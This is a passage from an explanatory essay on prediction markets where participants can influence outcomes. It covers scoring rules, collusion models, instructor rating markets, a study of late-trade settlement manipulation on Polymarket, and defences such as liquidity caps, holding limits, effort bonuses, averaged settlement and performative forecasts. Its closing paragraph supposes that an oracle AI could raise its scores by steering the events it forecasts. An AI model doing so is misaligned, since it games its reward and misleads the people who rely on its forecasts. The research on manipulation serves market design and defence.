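| Aligned quadratic rule for three insiders, ordinary market for the rest | $250 | $3,250 | $3,250 |

The average cost is usually lower. If everyone believes and reports a 0.5 chance of success, the aligned quadratic rule costs $250 per person on average, or $25,000 for a hundred people. At a 0.9 chance, the average cost for a hundred people is $81,000.

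The principal owes the most when the project succeeds, which is also when he is most able to pay. At these rates, a hundred forecasters cost $100,000, which is 1% of a success worth $10 million to him but more than he can afford if success is worth $50,000. Profit shares keep the bill in proportion to the result, but they too can leave him with very little. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* finds that a company minimises its worst-case regret, the most its profit can fall short of the best achievable, by paying each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the profit. One expert would receive half, ten would receive 91% between them, and a hundred would receive 99%.

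### One expert or a crowd

Suppose the principal is willing to risk $10,000. He can pay each of ten forecasters by the aligned quadratic rule multiplied by $1,000, or pay one expert by the same rule multiplied by $10,000. A study that moves a forecaster's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 is worth $160 to each of the ten and $1,600 to the expert. If the study costs $1,000, only the expert will run it. The principal should therefore prefer the expert when the answer depends on one expensive investigation, such as an audit of the project's code.

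A crowd is more useful when each person knows something different and the errors in their forecasts tend to average out. Suppose that an error of size e costs the principal $100,000 × e², and that each forecaster is typically off by 0.2, independently of the others. One person's error costs him $4,000 on average, and the error in the average of n forecasts costs $4,000/n. If each forecaster costs $250, his expected total cost is $4,250 with one, $2,000 with four, $2,900 with ten and $25,040 with a hundred, and four is the best number. If half of each person's average squared error comes from a mistake that everyone shares, the best number falls to three. In an ordinary market, extra traders do not raise the most he might have to pay, so he would have no reason to stop at three or four.

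Sometimes no single person knows enough to make a good forecast. In an example from Conitzer, one person sees x and another sees y. Each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the event to forecast is that the two match. Each person alone can only forecast 0.5, and a market in which they trade on their beliefs stays at 0.5, although together they know the answer. Conitzer suggests separating the people who hold relevant facts from those who are good at turning facts into probabilities. A principal who cannot afford to pay a crowd by an aligned rule could adapt this by paying one skilled forecaster to interview the staff. The staff could then not earn a forecasting payment through sabotage, but they also would not be paid for telling the forecaster what they know.

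## Predicting how traders behave when they also decide the outcome

A principal who cannot afford to pay a large group by an aligned rule may open an ordinary market anyway. Before opening it, he needs to predict how traders who can influence the outcome will behave, and judge how far he can trust the market price.

### Optimists and pessimists

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) give what they call the first formal analysis of the problem. In their model, a company runs a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Employees trade two assets with one another, without a market maker. One pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the other pays 1 if it fails. The employees start with different opinions about the project, and each has some private information. Each can help or hinder the project, at a cost that rises more and more steeply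 with the size of the effect.

The price in this model reveals everyone's private information, so traders still disagree only because they started with different opinions. Those more optimistic than the price bet on success and work for it, while those more pessimistic bet on failure and work against success.

Let m be the amount a trader adds to the *log-odds* of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). If she believes the probability of success is p_i and the price is p, the condition for her best effort simplifies to

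c′(m) = (p_i − p) / A_i,

where c′(m) is the cost of a little more effort and A_i measures how much she dislikes risk. She does more when the price is further from her belief. She does less when she dislikes risk, because she then holds a smaller bet.

Suppose two equally risk-averse traders put the probability of success at 0.5 and 0.1. The log-odds of the price are the average of theirs, so the price is 0.25. The optimist's probability is 0.25 above the price and the pessimist's is 0.15 below it. If effort costs m²/2 and A_i is 1 for both, the optimist raises the log-odds of success by 0.25 and the pessimist lowers them by 0.15. Most of their effort cancels, leaving a net upward push of 0.10 in log-odds. Without that push, the price would have been 0.23.

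The optimist works harder because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near one half. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when two traders are equally risk-averse, their net effort always favours the outcome with the lower market price. Their efforts cancel only when the price is one half, and their net effect never moves the price past one half. Together, the two traders make the outcome less certain, whereas a single forecaster under a symmetric scoring rule gains by making it more certain.

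The direction of the net push depends on assuming that harming the project costs as much as helping it. If harm cost half as much in the example, the pessimist would lower the log-odds by 0.30, and the net push would be against the project. The model also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen admit may be unrealistic. They assume this to keep the analysis simple and to separate changing the outcome from moving the price.

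The price is still a sensible forecast in this model, but the betting has changed the project's chances. A manager who sees a price of 0.25 learns the chances with the betting, not what they would have been without it. The price's reliability also depends on the form of risk aversion the model assumes. With other preferences, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect manipulation to bias the price as well.

### Two traders who fix the outcome

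In a small market, a trader notices how her trades affect the price and how others will respond. Chakraborty and Das study this with two players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private signal of 0 or 1, which could be an opinion of a course or knowledge of whether their own part of a product will be ready. Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, through a market scoring rule with an opening price of 0.5. They then vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and the market settles at the average of the two votes (0, 0.5 or 1). A "vote" stands for anything a player does to influence the outcome, such as finishing their part of the product or failing to.

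Bob might not trade. If he doesn't, he votes according to his signal, as he would without a market. If he does, he and Alice each care only about their own profit.

With the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the price from q to r earns (v − q)² − (v − r)² when the outcome is v. We can work out what the players do by reasoning backward from the end of the game.

Alice's vote follows from her trade. If she raised the price, she earns more from a higher outcome, so she votes 1. If she lowered it, she votes 0. Her signal no longer affects how she votes, and Bob can predict her vote from the price.

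Suppose Alice raised the price to r. Bob then knows that the outcome will be 1 if he votes 1 and 0.5 if he votes 0. Either way, he can move the price to match the outcome, which earns him the square of the distance between r and the outcome. He therefore picks the outcome further from r, regardless of his own signal. He agrees with Alice and votes 1 if r is below 0.75, and votes against her if r is above 0.75.

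If Alice is sure that Bob will trade, she raises the price to 0.75, the highest price at which he will still agree. Bob raises it to 1, and both vote 1. She earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625, for a total of 0.25, the most this market can lose. They could equally well have moved the price to 0.25 and then 0. They need no secret agreement, because Bob can learn everything he needs to know from Alice's trade.

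The scoring rule determines how the players split the profit. Alice receives 75% under the quadratic rule and about 68% under the logarithmic rule, where Bob stops agreeing at a price of 0.8. She receives about 78% under the spherical rule, another common strictly proper rule.

How much Alice and Bob each earn also depends on who has more control over the outcome. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, an earlier and shorter version of the work, Chakraborty and Das (2014) note that one player's vote could count for more. If Alice's vote counts for 90% of the outcome, Bob agrees up to a price of 0.95, so she earns 0.2475 and he earns 0.0025. If her vote counts for only 10%, he agrees only up to 0.55, so she earns 0.0475 and he earns 0.2025.

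### When the price is informative

Coordination becomes risky for Alice when Bob may stay out, because if he does, he will vote honestly and may not vote with her. In an example from the paper, she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that his signal is 1. She has two plans worth considering and votes 1 under both.

She can set the price to 0.75 and hope that Bob joins her. If π is the probability that he does not trade, she expects to earn 0.1875 − 0.0625π. Alternatively, she can treat Bob as an honest voter and set the price to the outcome she expects, (1 + 0.75π)/2, which earns her (0.375π)² on average. When that price is above 0.75, Bob will vote against her if he trades, but she is betting that he won't trade.

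The two plans earn Alice the same amount when π is about 0.954, so she forecasts honestly only if Bob has less than a 4.6% chance of trading. If he has a 10% chance, the coordinating plan earns her 0.131 and the honest forecast earns her 0.114. If he has a 2% chance, the coordinating plan earns her 0.126 and the honest forecast earns her 0.135. These are the possible results when he has a 2% chance of trading.

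| | Bob trades | Bob stays out and votes 1 | Bob stays out and votes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final price if Alice sets 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice's profit | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Final price if Alice sets 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice's profit | −0.14 | 0.23 | −0.14 |

The crossover point depends on the scoring rule and on Alice's beliefs about Bob's signal. Under all three rules, Bob must be at least 80% likely to stay out before she forecasts honestly. Under the quadratic rule, she never forecasts honestly if she thinks his two signals are equally likely. In this model, having half of the people who decide the outcome not trade is far from enough to make a market safe.

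When Alice forecasts honestly, an observer who knows how likely Bob is to trade can work out her belief about his signal from her price. If her own signal affects that belief, the observer can also identify her signal, even if she votes against it. When she coordinates instead, she always picks one of two fixed prices, so her choice shows only which signal she thinks Bob is more likely to have. If both signals are equally common and equally reliable, she also votes according to her own signal, so her price still reveals it. But the observer cannot tell from the price how confident she is, and Bob's information is lost if he trades.

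Whenever Bob trades, he moves the final price to exactly the right value, whether he has coordinated with Alice or voted against her. The designer therefore cannot tell from a good forecasting record which of these Bob did.

The traders' incentives also depend on the opening price. Suppose Bob is certain to trade and a quadratic market opens at 0.8. If Alice lowers the price to 0.25, Bob lowers it to 0 and both vote 0. Together they earn 0.64, of which Alice gets 0.5775. She cannot make money by raising the price, because Bob would vote against her. As in the model of Ottaviani and Sørensen, the traders push towards the outcome that the market priced as unlikely, but here the reason is that the market maker loses most when its opening price is badly wrong. A principal who opens the market at an optimistic price for his own project therefore increases the amount traders can earn by making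 it fail.

### More voters and more traders

Adding honest voters who do not trade reduces Alice and Bob's control over the outcome. With n such voters, the two players decide only 2/(n + 2) of it. Chakraborty and Das sketch this case and again find two kinds of equilibrium. If Bob is likely to trade, Alice still picks an uninformative price, but Bob now agrees or disagrees with her depending on his signal, so his trade reveals what he knows. If he is unlikely to trade, her price matches the outcome she expects. If he does trade, that price determines his vote, so his signal stays hidden.

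Traders with no influence over the outcome affect the game less. Those who trade before Alice only alter the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob do not affect him or Alice. Traders between them complicate the problem because Alice no longer knows what price Bob will see. Chakraborty (2017), in *On the Aggregation of Subjective Inputs from Multiple Sources*, simulated this case 100,000 times with ten traders in between. When Alice and Bob both kept to their strategies from the two-player game, each earned at least as much on average as when either of them was truthful. The simulation did not cover every possible strategy, so other strategies might earn them more.

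Freeman and colleagues allow any number of traders and voters, and set each share's payout to the fraction of voters who report that the event happened. One of m voters can therefore change a share's value by at most 1/m. They still have to limit how much money each voter can stake, because a voter with enough shares could gain enough from even a small change to make lying worthwhile.

Adding voters helps less when some voters have more votes than others. Traders on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, can dispute how a bet has settled, and holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on the dispute. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that a few large holders have enough votes to influence the result. A large holder who has also bet on the question is in much the same position as Alice, no matter how many small holders vote.

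### The instructor rating markets

Before publishing this model, Chakraborty and Das helped run markets of the same kind, described in *Instructor Rating Markets* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2013). In the autumn of 2010, people at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State traded on how students would rate the instructors of ten classes. The markets ran for five periods of about two weeks each. At the end of each period, students in a class rated their instructor with a thumbs-up, worth 100, or a thumbs-down, worth 0. From the third period they could also choose a neutral 50. Each share paid the average rating.

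Anyone at the institute could trade, but only students in the class could rate. Of 226 registered users, 198 made at least one trade. The number of active traders fell from 117 in the first period to 33 in the last, while at least 70 people gave ratings in every period. Traders used virtual currency and had a chance to win prizes of $20 to $150, most of which depended on their rank. Some classes had only three to five raters, and the trading website showed how many people had rated, so a student could easily work out how much her rating counted.

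The prices contained new information. Their four-day average explained 58% of the variation in the next ratings, compared with 48% for the previous ratings. Once the researchers took prices into account, the previous ratings added nothing statistically significant, though the sample had only 40 observations.

Most of the new information came from students in the class. To separate it from old information, Chakraborty and colleagues looked at trades made when the price was between an instructor's last rating and the next one. Students in the class moved the price towards the next rating 53.5% of the time. Outsiders did so 47.7% of the time, so they moved it back towards the last rating more often than not.

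These results fit honest trading, but they would also fit students who traded first and then rated to match their trades. A better test of whether the ratings reflected students' opinions is to compare them with the university's own end-of-semester evaluations, which nobody could bet on. Across the seven computer science classes, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86, which makes widespread manipulation unlikely. But with seven classes and ratings averaged over three periods, a few dishonest ratings in one class could easily go undetected.

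The researchers also searched for groups of students who gave the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units of virtual currency on that class. The clearest case involved three students who controlled 20% of one class's rating. They sold its shares, rated the instructor low and made about 9,000 units between them. It was the lowest rating that class received. Three students who honestly disliked the class and expected a low rating might have made the same trades and given the same ratings. Some pairs made smaller profits in other markets, but most markets showed no sign of successful collusion.

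Chakraborty and colleagues were surprised to find so little manipulation. They suggest that students may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving useful feedback than about winning a prize. The stakes were also low. In the last three periods, everyone began with 50,000 units of currency and 100 shares in each class. A student in a class with five raters could add 2,000 units to the value of her shares by changing a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up. With shares at around 80, that was about 1.5% of her starting wealth, and it would have only slightly improved her chance of a prize.

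### Higher stakes and hidden traders

The two-player model leaves out much of what might restrain Alice and Bob. They lose nothing by voting against their signals. At a price of 0.75, Bob earns the same from either vote, so even a slight preference for honesty would make him vote according to his signal. Alice would then have to leave him a larger profit to get him to vote her way. The players also trade only once. If Alice could trade again after Bob, she might reverse her bet before voting, and he could no longer predict her vote from the price. The model also assumes everyone knows that Alice can influence the outcome.

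In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) study a trader who is harder to spot and has to pay for her influence. She bets on whether the price of an asset will rise, then pushes the price up by buying some of the asset just before the bet settles. The market makers, who set prices in both markets, cannot distinguish her from anyone else, but they know how often such a trader appears. The more often she manipulates the price, the less they react to late purchases, and the less each purchase moves it. She therefore manipulates only some of the time. Ordinary bettors lose money to her and to the market maker who sells them their bets.

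They tested the model on a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. After trading in the contract began in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on the exchange Binance increased by about half in the last ten seconds of each window. When the bet was close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price movement disappeared within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a lasting effect.

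The researchers then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months and broke even in the others.

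Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits, so they may have included some lucky traders. A rule change in August 2026 provides better evidence. Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon taken over the final minute, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The burst of late trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. The 921 accounts picked out by the same selection method made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts selected for good luck would also have done worse later, so the change in trading patterns is stronger evidence than the fall in profits.

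### Estimating the incentive before launch

Once a trader has placed her bets, her gain from changing the outcome is her pay gap multiplied by the size of the change, as it is for a single forecaster. Suppose a quadratic rating market multiplies its payments by $1,000 and a trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7. An outcome of 1 then pays her $400 more than an outcome of 0, so her pay gap is $400. If she is one of five raters, changing her rating from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 0.2 and earns her $80. If she is one of a hundred, it earns her $4. If three of the five raters agree to make this change, she earns $240 on her bet.

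The designer should also count any shares he gives traders at the start, since they add to the pay gap. In the instructor rating markets, the free shares gave every student a reason to rate her own instructor highly, even if she never traded. Starting students with cash alone would have avoided this.

He can also find out who is likely to trade. In a project team of ten, it matters whether the people who can delay the launch will trade, and whether they can see one another's trades. He can use the two-player model as a warning but not as a forecast, because its 80% threshold assumes that only two people decide the outcome and that traders have no scruples.

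None of these models predicts how many people will manipulate the outcome. Most of the Rensselaer students apparently did not, though the prizes were small and they cared about the classes. On Polymarket, only about one account in 300 was suspected of manipulation, yet those accounts took millions of dollars. Designers should therefore base their estimates on the few people with the most influence and the fewest scruples, and measure the outcome independently, as the Rensselaer researchers did with the official evaluations.

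## Setting the market maker's liquidity, side payments and settlement

A principal who opens a market with an automated market maker decides how much money the market maker can lose, and so how much a saboteur could take from it. The principal can also limit how much each person trades, pay insiders to work towards the good outcome, and choose how the market settles. He needs to make these choices before trading opens, based on an estimate of the least a harmful action would cost someone.

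### What the market maker offers a saboteur

Suppose a market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule, and the price of success is p. The price of failure is then 1 − p. A trader who can make the project fail buys shares in failure until they cost almost 1 each, and then makes it fail. She earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's, which comes to at most

b ln 1 − b ln(1 − p) = b ln(1/(1 − p)).

With b = 100 and a price of 0.95, the limit is 300. She can get close to it by buying 754 shares in failure for 455, which raises their price from 0.05 to 0.99. When the project fails, the shares pay 754 and she makes 299.

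She doesn't need much money. If she can spend only 20, she still makes 149, because the first shares she buys are the cheapest. She also doesn't need complete control. If she can only reduce the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.5, her best trade moves the price to 0.5 and earns her 83 on average.

| Price of success | Most a saboteur can earn with b = 100 | Largest safe b if sabotage costs her 50 |
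|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69 | 72.1 |
| 0.80 | 161 | 31.1 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 461 | 10.9 |
| 0.999 | 691 | 7.2 |

Causing the harms that traders think least likely therefore pays the most. Even a project with a 99% chance of success needs protection, because its failure shares cost a cent each and pay a dollar if the project fails.

A saboteur cannot increase her profit by pushing up the price of success before she bets against it, because her loss on the way up cancels the extra gain on the way down. But the formula limits only her profit from the market maker. If other traders push the price back up, she can bet against them as well.

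### The price of a safe market

Let c be the cost of sabotage to the trader, including the risk of getting caught. The market maker offers her too little to make it worthwhile if

b < c / ln(1/(1 − p)).

If sabotage costs a trader 50 and the price of success is 0.95, b must be below 16.7. This limit is slightly stricter than necessary if she could also profit honestly, because she would give up that profit by sabotaging the project.

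The largest safe b shrinks towards zero as the price approaches 1, so no value is safe at every price. The principal can cap the price, for example at 0.99, by having the market maker refuse trades that would push it higher. He then needs a b below 10.9. He can also use a quadratic market, in which a saboteur can never earn more than the number that multiplies the payments. If that number is 50, sabotage that costs 50 is unprofitable at any price.

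Either way, honest traders earn less. Suppose the price of success is 0.95 and a trader knows that the true chance is 0.80. With b = 100, she lowers the price to 0.80. She loses 17.2 if the project succeeds and gains 138.6 if it fails, so she expects

0.8 × (−17.2) + 0.2 × 138.6 = 14.0.

With b = 16.7, she expects to earn only 2.3. The quadratic market with payments multiplied by 50 would give her 1.1. If a study to find the true chance cost 10, she would not do it in either of these safe markets.

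Changing b cannot improve the ratio between the reward for honest information and the reward for sabotage, because it multiplies both by the same amount. At a price of 0.95, sabotage pays about 21 times as much as knowing that the true chance is 0.80. If the principal set b to about 72 to pay an honest trader 10 for this knowledge, sabotage would pay 214. At a price of 0.5, sabotage pays only 3.6 times as much as the same knowledge. Markets on events that could go either way are therefore much easier to protect than markets on unlikely disasters.

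### Limits on what each person can trade

Limiting holdings protects the market and costs honest traders less. Each share in failure pays at most 1, so if nobody may hold more than 50, nobody can gain more than 50 by making the project fail. This is true for every price and every value of b.

The principal could therefore keep b at 100. The trader who knows that the true chance is 0.80 would buy her 50 shares, which would lower the price from 0.95 to 0.92. She would expect to earn 6.8, almost three times what she would earn with b = 16.7 and no limit. But it would take four people with her knowledge, instead of one, to bring the price down to 0.80. The market maker's greatest possible loss would also be larger. If the market opens at 0.5, that loss is 69 with b = 100 and 12 with b = 16.7.

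The limit also fails if one person can trade through several accounts or get her friends to buy shares for her. A company that knows its staff can at least check for this, but doing so is very hard on an anonymous exchange.

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, proposed a different kind of limit, for a manipulator who wants the final price to be as high as possible, does not care how much money she loses, and cannot influence the event. Their example is a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper. The paper's author, who is about to be considered for tenure, might happily lose money to make the paper look promising.

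If the other traders know who she is, they ignore her trades. If they do not suspect that she exists, she does best by trading as if she had the most favourable information possible. If they are unsure, she varies the information she pretends to have, because honest traders may have the most extreme information so rarely that trading on it would give her away.

Huang and Shoham studied a remedy for the case in which nobody suspects the manipulator. No trade may move the price by more than a fixed amount L, and traders take turns until they have nothing to add. A trader who moves the price by less than L has shown everything she knows, since she could have moved it further. The manipulator pretends to have extreme information, so she usually keeps moving the price after the others have finished. The market should therefore stop when all traders but one have made a move smaller than L.

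Simulations tested the rule with two to four traders. In the reported two-trader results, the manipulator was the last to finish more than 80% of the time in most settings with a small enough limit. At best, stopping early removed about 90% of the error she would have caused. With the limit that gave the most accurate price, trading often took fewer than ten rounds. The rule worked less well when honest traders also tended to have very favourable information, because they were then harder to tell apart from the manipulator.

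Some of this carries over to traders who can change the event. A limit on each trade does little by itself, because a saboteur can trade again. Suppose b = 100, the price is 0.95, and each trade may move it by at most 0.02. If nobody else trades, her first trade earns her 34 if the project fails, which is less than the 50 that sabotage costs her. Her second trade raises the total to 59, which is enough to make sabotage profitable. The principal therefore has to limit her total holdings or stop the market before her second trade.

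Huang and Shoham's manipulator is bluffing, so stopping the market early can make the price more accurate by excluding her last trades. This argument does not apply to a saboteur who bets everything on failure, because her trades correctly predict the outcome. Stopping early keeps her information out of the price, and the project still fails if she has already bought enough shares to make sabotage worthwhile.

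Her persistence may still be a useful warning. If one employee keeps betting on failure after everyone else has stopped trading, the principal has good reason to look at her part of the project. He should do so with an open mind, since an engineer who had found a serious fault would trade the same way.

Lowering b reduces a saboteur's profit but makes it cheaper to distort the price. Someone who raises the price of a doomed project from 0.5 to 0.95 loses 230 when b = 100, but only 38 when b = 16.7. A principal who worries about both sabotage and price manipulation should limit holdings rather than set b very low.

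### Paying insiders for effort

The principal can pay people more for doing their jobs instead of shrinking the reward for harm. Di and colleagues calculated how much more the principal would need to pay the two employees in their model, again called Alice and Bob.

The project lasts for a fixed number of weeks. Each week, Alice decides whether to work hard and then changes the market's forecast, and then Bob does the same. Neither can see how hard the other works, so they infer it from the forecasts. The project's chance of success is the share of the possible hard work that they do, weighted by each person's influence. If they have equal influence, and one works hard every week while the other never does, the chance is 0.5.

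Di and colleagues first consider employees who gain and lose nothing by working hard, apart from its effect on their bets. In their example, the project lasts two weeks, Alice and Bob have equal influence, and the opening forecast is 0.75. Alice loafs in both weeks and Bob works hard in both. The forecast moves to 0.5, 0.875, 0.6875 and finally 0.8125, although the true chance of success is 0.5. Bob's final forecast is so far off because the model assumes that he accepts Alice's forecasts without question.

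Now suppose that each of them receives a payment for every week of hard work, and let α be that payment minus the cost of the effort. Let v be Alice's share of the influence. If α is greater than both v²/2 and (1 − v)²/2, both employees work hard every week and the forecast goes straight to 1.

If the two employees have equal influence, α must be above 1/8. The model's market uses the quadratic rule with its payments doubled, so the most anyone can earn from one trade is 2. If the principal rescales the market so that this maximum is $1,000, the net payment must exceed $62.50 per person per week, or $250 in total for the two-week project. If working hard feels to Bob like losing $100 a week, the principal must pay him more than $162.50 a week. If one employee has three quarters of the influence, the net payment must exceed about $141 per person per week.

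The payment works because, in the last week, Bob can usually expect the same trading profit whether he loafs and lowers the forecast or works hard and raises it. Even a tiny payment for effort would then make working the better choice. Working earns him less than loafing when the forecast is already close to 1, because he has little room to raise it. If it is exactly 1, he earns nothing in the market by working, but he can loaf, lower the forecast to 0.875 and expect a profit of 1/32, or about $16 in the rescaled market. The required payment of 1/8 is four times that, so it is more than enough in the last week.

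The market can still produce honest forecasts if the burden of hard work outweighs the employees' reward for it. If the difference is large enough and a further condition on Alice's influence holds, both employees loaf throughout and report 0. Di and colleagues count this as a success for the market, because the employees would have loafed without it too. The principal gets an accurate forecast, but the project still fails, so he should check that the job itself rewards hard work enough before he worries about the market.

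Di and colleagues prove this result only for projects of two and four weeks, and they call their simulations of longer projects inconclusive. They also assume that employees are risk-neutral and can harm the project only by working slowly. An employee who can also delete the code on the last night may gain much more.

The payment also requires the manager to see who is working hard. Di and colleagues argue that managers can usually tell over time, and they simplify the model by assuming that managers notice at once. But the sabotage a principal fears most looks like bad luck, so he cannot make a payment depend on whether it happened.

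Because he can always see whether the project succeeded, he can limit each insider to 50 failure shares and promise each of them 50 if it succeeds. He has to pay this bonus outside the market, since a bonus inside the scoring rule would cancel out. An insider who holds 50 failure shares then receives 50 whatever happens, and one who holds fewer is better off if the project succeeds. No insider can profit by making it fail, even if sabotage is free. For ten insiders, this costs at most 500 on top of the market maker's losses. A slightly larger bonus would make all of them prefer success.

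### Settling the bets

A trader may not need to change the project if she can change the measurement that settles the market. The five-minute Bitcoin bets that Dai and colleagues studied show how cheap this can be. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Although the Bitcoin market was much larger, a manipulator only had to move it for the last few seconds to win the bet. Bitcoin's price usually changed by less than a tenth of a percent over the five minutes, and when it was near the threshold, a push of a few hundredths of a percent could decide who received the whole dollar.

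The suspicious windows were also more likely than normal ones to fall when few people were trading and a given purchase moved the price further. Weekends accounted for 44% of suspicious windows, compared with 27% of normal ones.

#### Who loses

In the model, an ordinary bettor loses money even when no manipulator is involved in her own bet. Someone first buys a contract that pays if the asset finishes above a threshold. Two orders to buy or sell the asset follow, the second just before settlement. Because the second order may come from a manipulator, the market maker raises the asset's price less than usual if that order is a purchase.

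Dai and colleagues give an example in which the asset is worth either 1 or −1, the threshold is 0, and 30% of ordinary orders come from someone who knows the true value. An early sale lowers the price to −0.3. Without manipulators, a late purchase would return the price to 0, and the contract would have a 50% chance of paying. With manipulators, the price recovers only to about −0.03, and the chance is 37%. Averaged over all cases, an ordinary buyer's chance of being paid falls from 0.50 to 0.47, but the contract still costs her 0.50. By their formulas, manipulators make only about 4% of contract purchases in this example.

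Most of the money ordinary bettors lose goes to the market maker who sells the contracts. In the example, he keeps about 73% of the money they lose, another 20% pays for the manipulator's purchases of the asset, and she keeps the remaining 7%.

The Polymarket data show a different split. In the suspicious windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million, while the suspected manipulators made the corresponding gains. Market makers may still gain from manipulation on average, as the model predicts, since they earned $3.1 million in the other windows, but those earnings could also be ordinary trading profits.

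Dai and colleagues argue against an innocent explanation for the late trades, which is that a market maker who had sold many contracts bought Bitcoin to protect himself against a rise. They say he would have had almost nothing to protect when one side was already 90% likely to win, yet late trading overturned many of those bets. He would also have bought gradually as he sold contracts, but the purchases came in a burst at the end.

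The market makers on Polymarket seem to have noticed the danger. In the last ten seconds of bets that were still close to even, they offered about 64% less to trade near the current price, relative to bets whose result was already fairly clear. An automated market maker with a fixed b would have kept offering the same terms. A principal can imitate the Polymarket market makers by lowering b in steps as the deadline approaches. Lowering b never increases his greatest possible loss if he scores each trade with the b in force at the time.

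#### Longer bets and averaged prices

Dai and colleagues recommend longer bets or settling on an average price. A longer bet gives ordinary trading more time to move the price so far from the threshold that a push at the end changes nothing. In their model, a push can matter only if the earlier purchases and sales almost balance. With the numbers in the example, the chance of this is 50% after one order, 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty.

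Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled in the same way as the five-minute one, fits this prediction. Net buying or selling on Binance rose by about 7% in the ten seconds before the fifteen-minute contract settled, and the researchers detected no effect on the price. The rise for the five-minute contract was about 50%.

Settling a contract on an average price reduces the effect of pushing the price just before settlement. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July. According to Dai and colleagues, Polymarket announced on 30 July that it would stop settling these contracts on a single price. From 7 August, it settled the five-minute contract on the average price over the last 30 seconds, and the fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts on the average over the last 60 seconds. On 14 August, it extended the five-minute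 contract's averaging period to 60 seconds.

The suspected manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute, but the researchers found no sign of this. Some of them may have left because of the publicity, so the new rule may not be the only reason their profits collapsed.

A company can apply the same idea to its own markets. If a market settles on the number of open bugs at noon on Friday, an engineer who bet on a low number can close twenty at 11:55 and reopen them afterwards. Averaging several readings, some taken at times nobody knows in advance, makes this much harder. It also helps if someone who cannot trade takes the readings.

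The company can also avoid payouts that depend on a threshold. Suppose a trader holds 50 shares that each pay 1 if customers rate a product at least 4 out of 5, and the rating is 3.98. Raising it to 4 earns her 50. If each share instead paid the rating divided by 5, the same change would earn her 0.20. But the price would then forecast the average rating, which may not be what the company needs to know.

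None of these settlement rules protects the project itself. If a trader can make it fail permanently, every reading will show the failure, and a market that settles on the average reading will pay her in full.

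## Scoring forecasts that change the event once announced

A performative forecast changes the event it predicts because people act on what the forecaster announces. A principal can avoid this by keeping the forecast secret until the event is over, but many forecasts are useful only if people read them beforehand.

### Self-fulfilling reports

Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces probability r. The report is *self-fulfilling*, or a *fixed point*, if f(r) = r. Being a fixed point is the natural standard of honesty here, since any other report is wrong once people have reacted to it.

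Suppose that f(r) = 0.2 + 0.4r. The only honest report is then 1/3. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected payment for announcing r is

f(r)[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − f(r))[1 − r²] = 0.8 − 0.2r².

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.792 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

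The forecaster earns the most by announcing that the event is impossible, although she knows it will then have a one-in-five chance. The report with the highest expected payment, taking into account its own effect on the event, is called *performatively optimal*.

An honest report does not always exist. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the result to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed in 1954 that an honest report exists whenever f is continuous. If you plot f(r) against r, the curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so it must meet the diagonal unless it jumps. In the Covid-19 example from the first section, the curve jumps across the diagonal at one half, so no forecast is correct.

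Even then, a forecaster can look accurate by randomising. If an outbreak always follows a forecast of 0.49 and never follows one of 0.51, she can announce each with equal chance. Outbreaks then follow half her forecasts, as forecasts of about one half imply, and only someone who checked the two forecasts separately would see the error. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy checks of this kind, however people respond to the forecasts. But this doesn't give a paid forecaster a reason to use such an algorithm.

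### Why honesty does not pay best

In the example, the forecaster's expected payment is G(f(r)) − (r − f(r))². The first term rises as the event becomes more predictable, and the second is the penalty for inaccuracy. If she lowers her report by 0.01 from the honest 1/3, the event becomes slightly less likely and so more predictable, which raises the first term by 0.00135. The penalty is only 0.00004 because it is the square of a small error, so the lie increases her expected payment.

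*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that other strictly proper rules have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider an expert, human or AI, who knows how people will respond to her forecast, while the principal does not. They were particularly interested in *oracle AI*, a proposed system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system would be less safe than it sounds if it earned higher scores by steering events.

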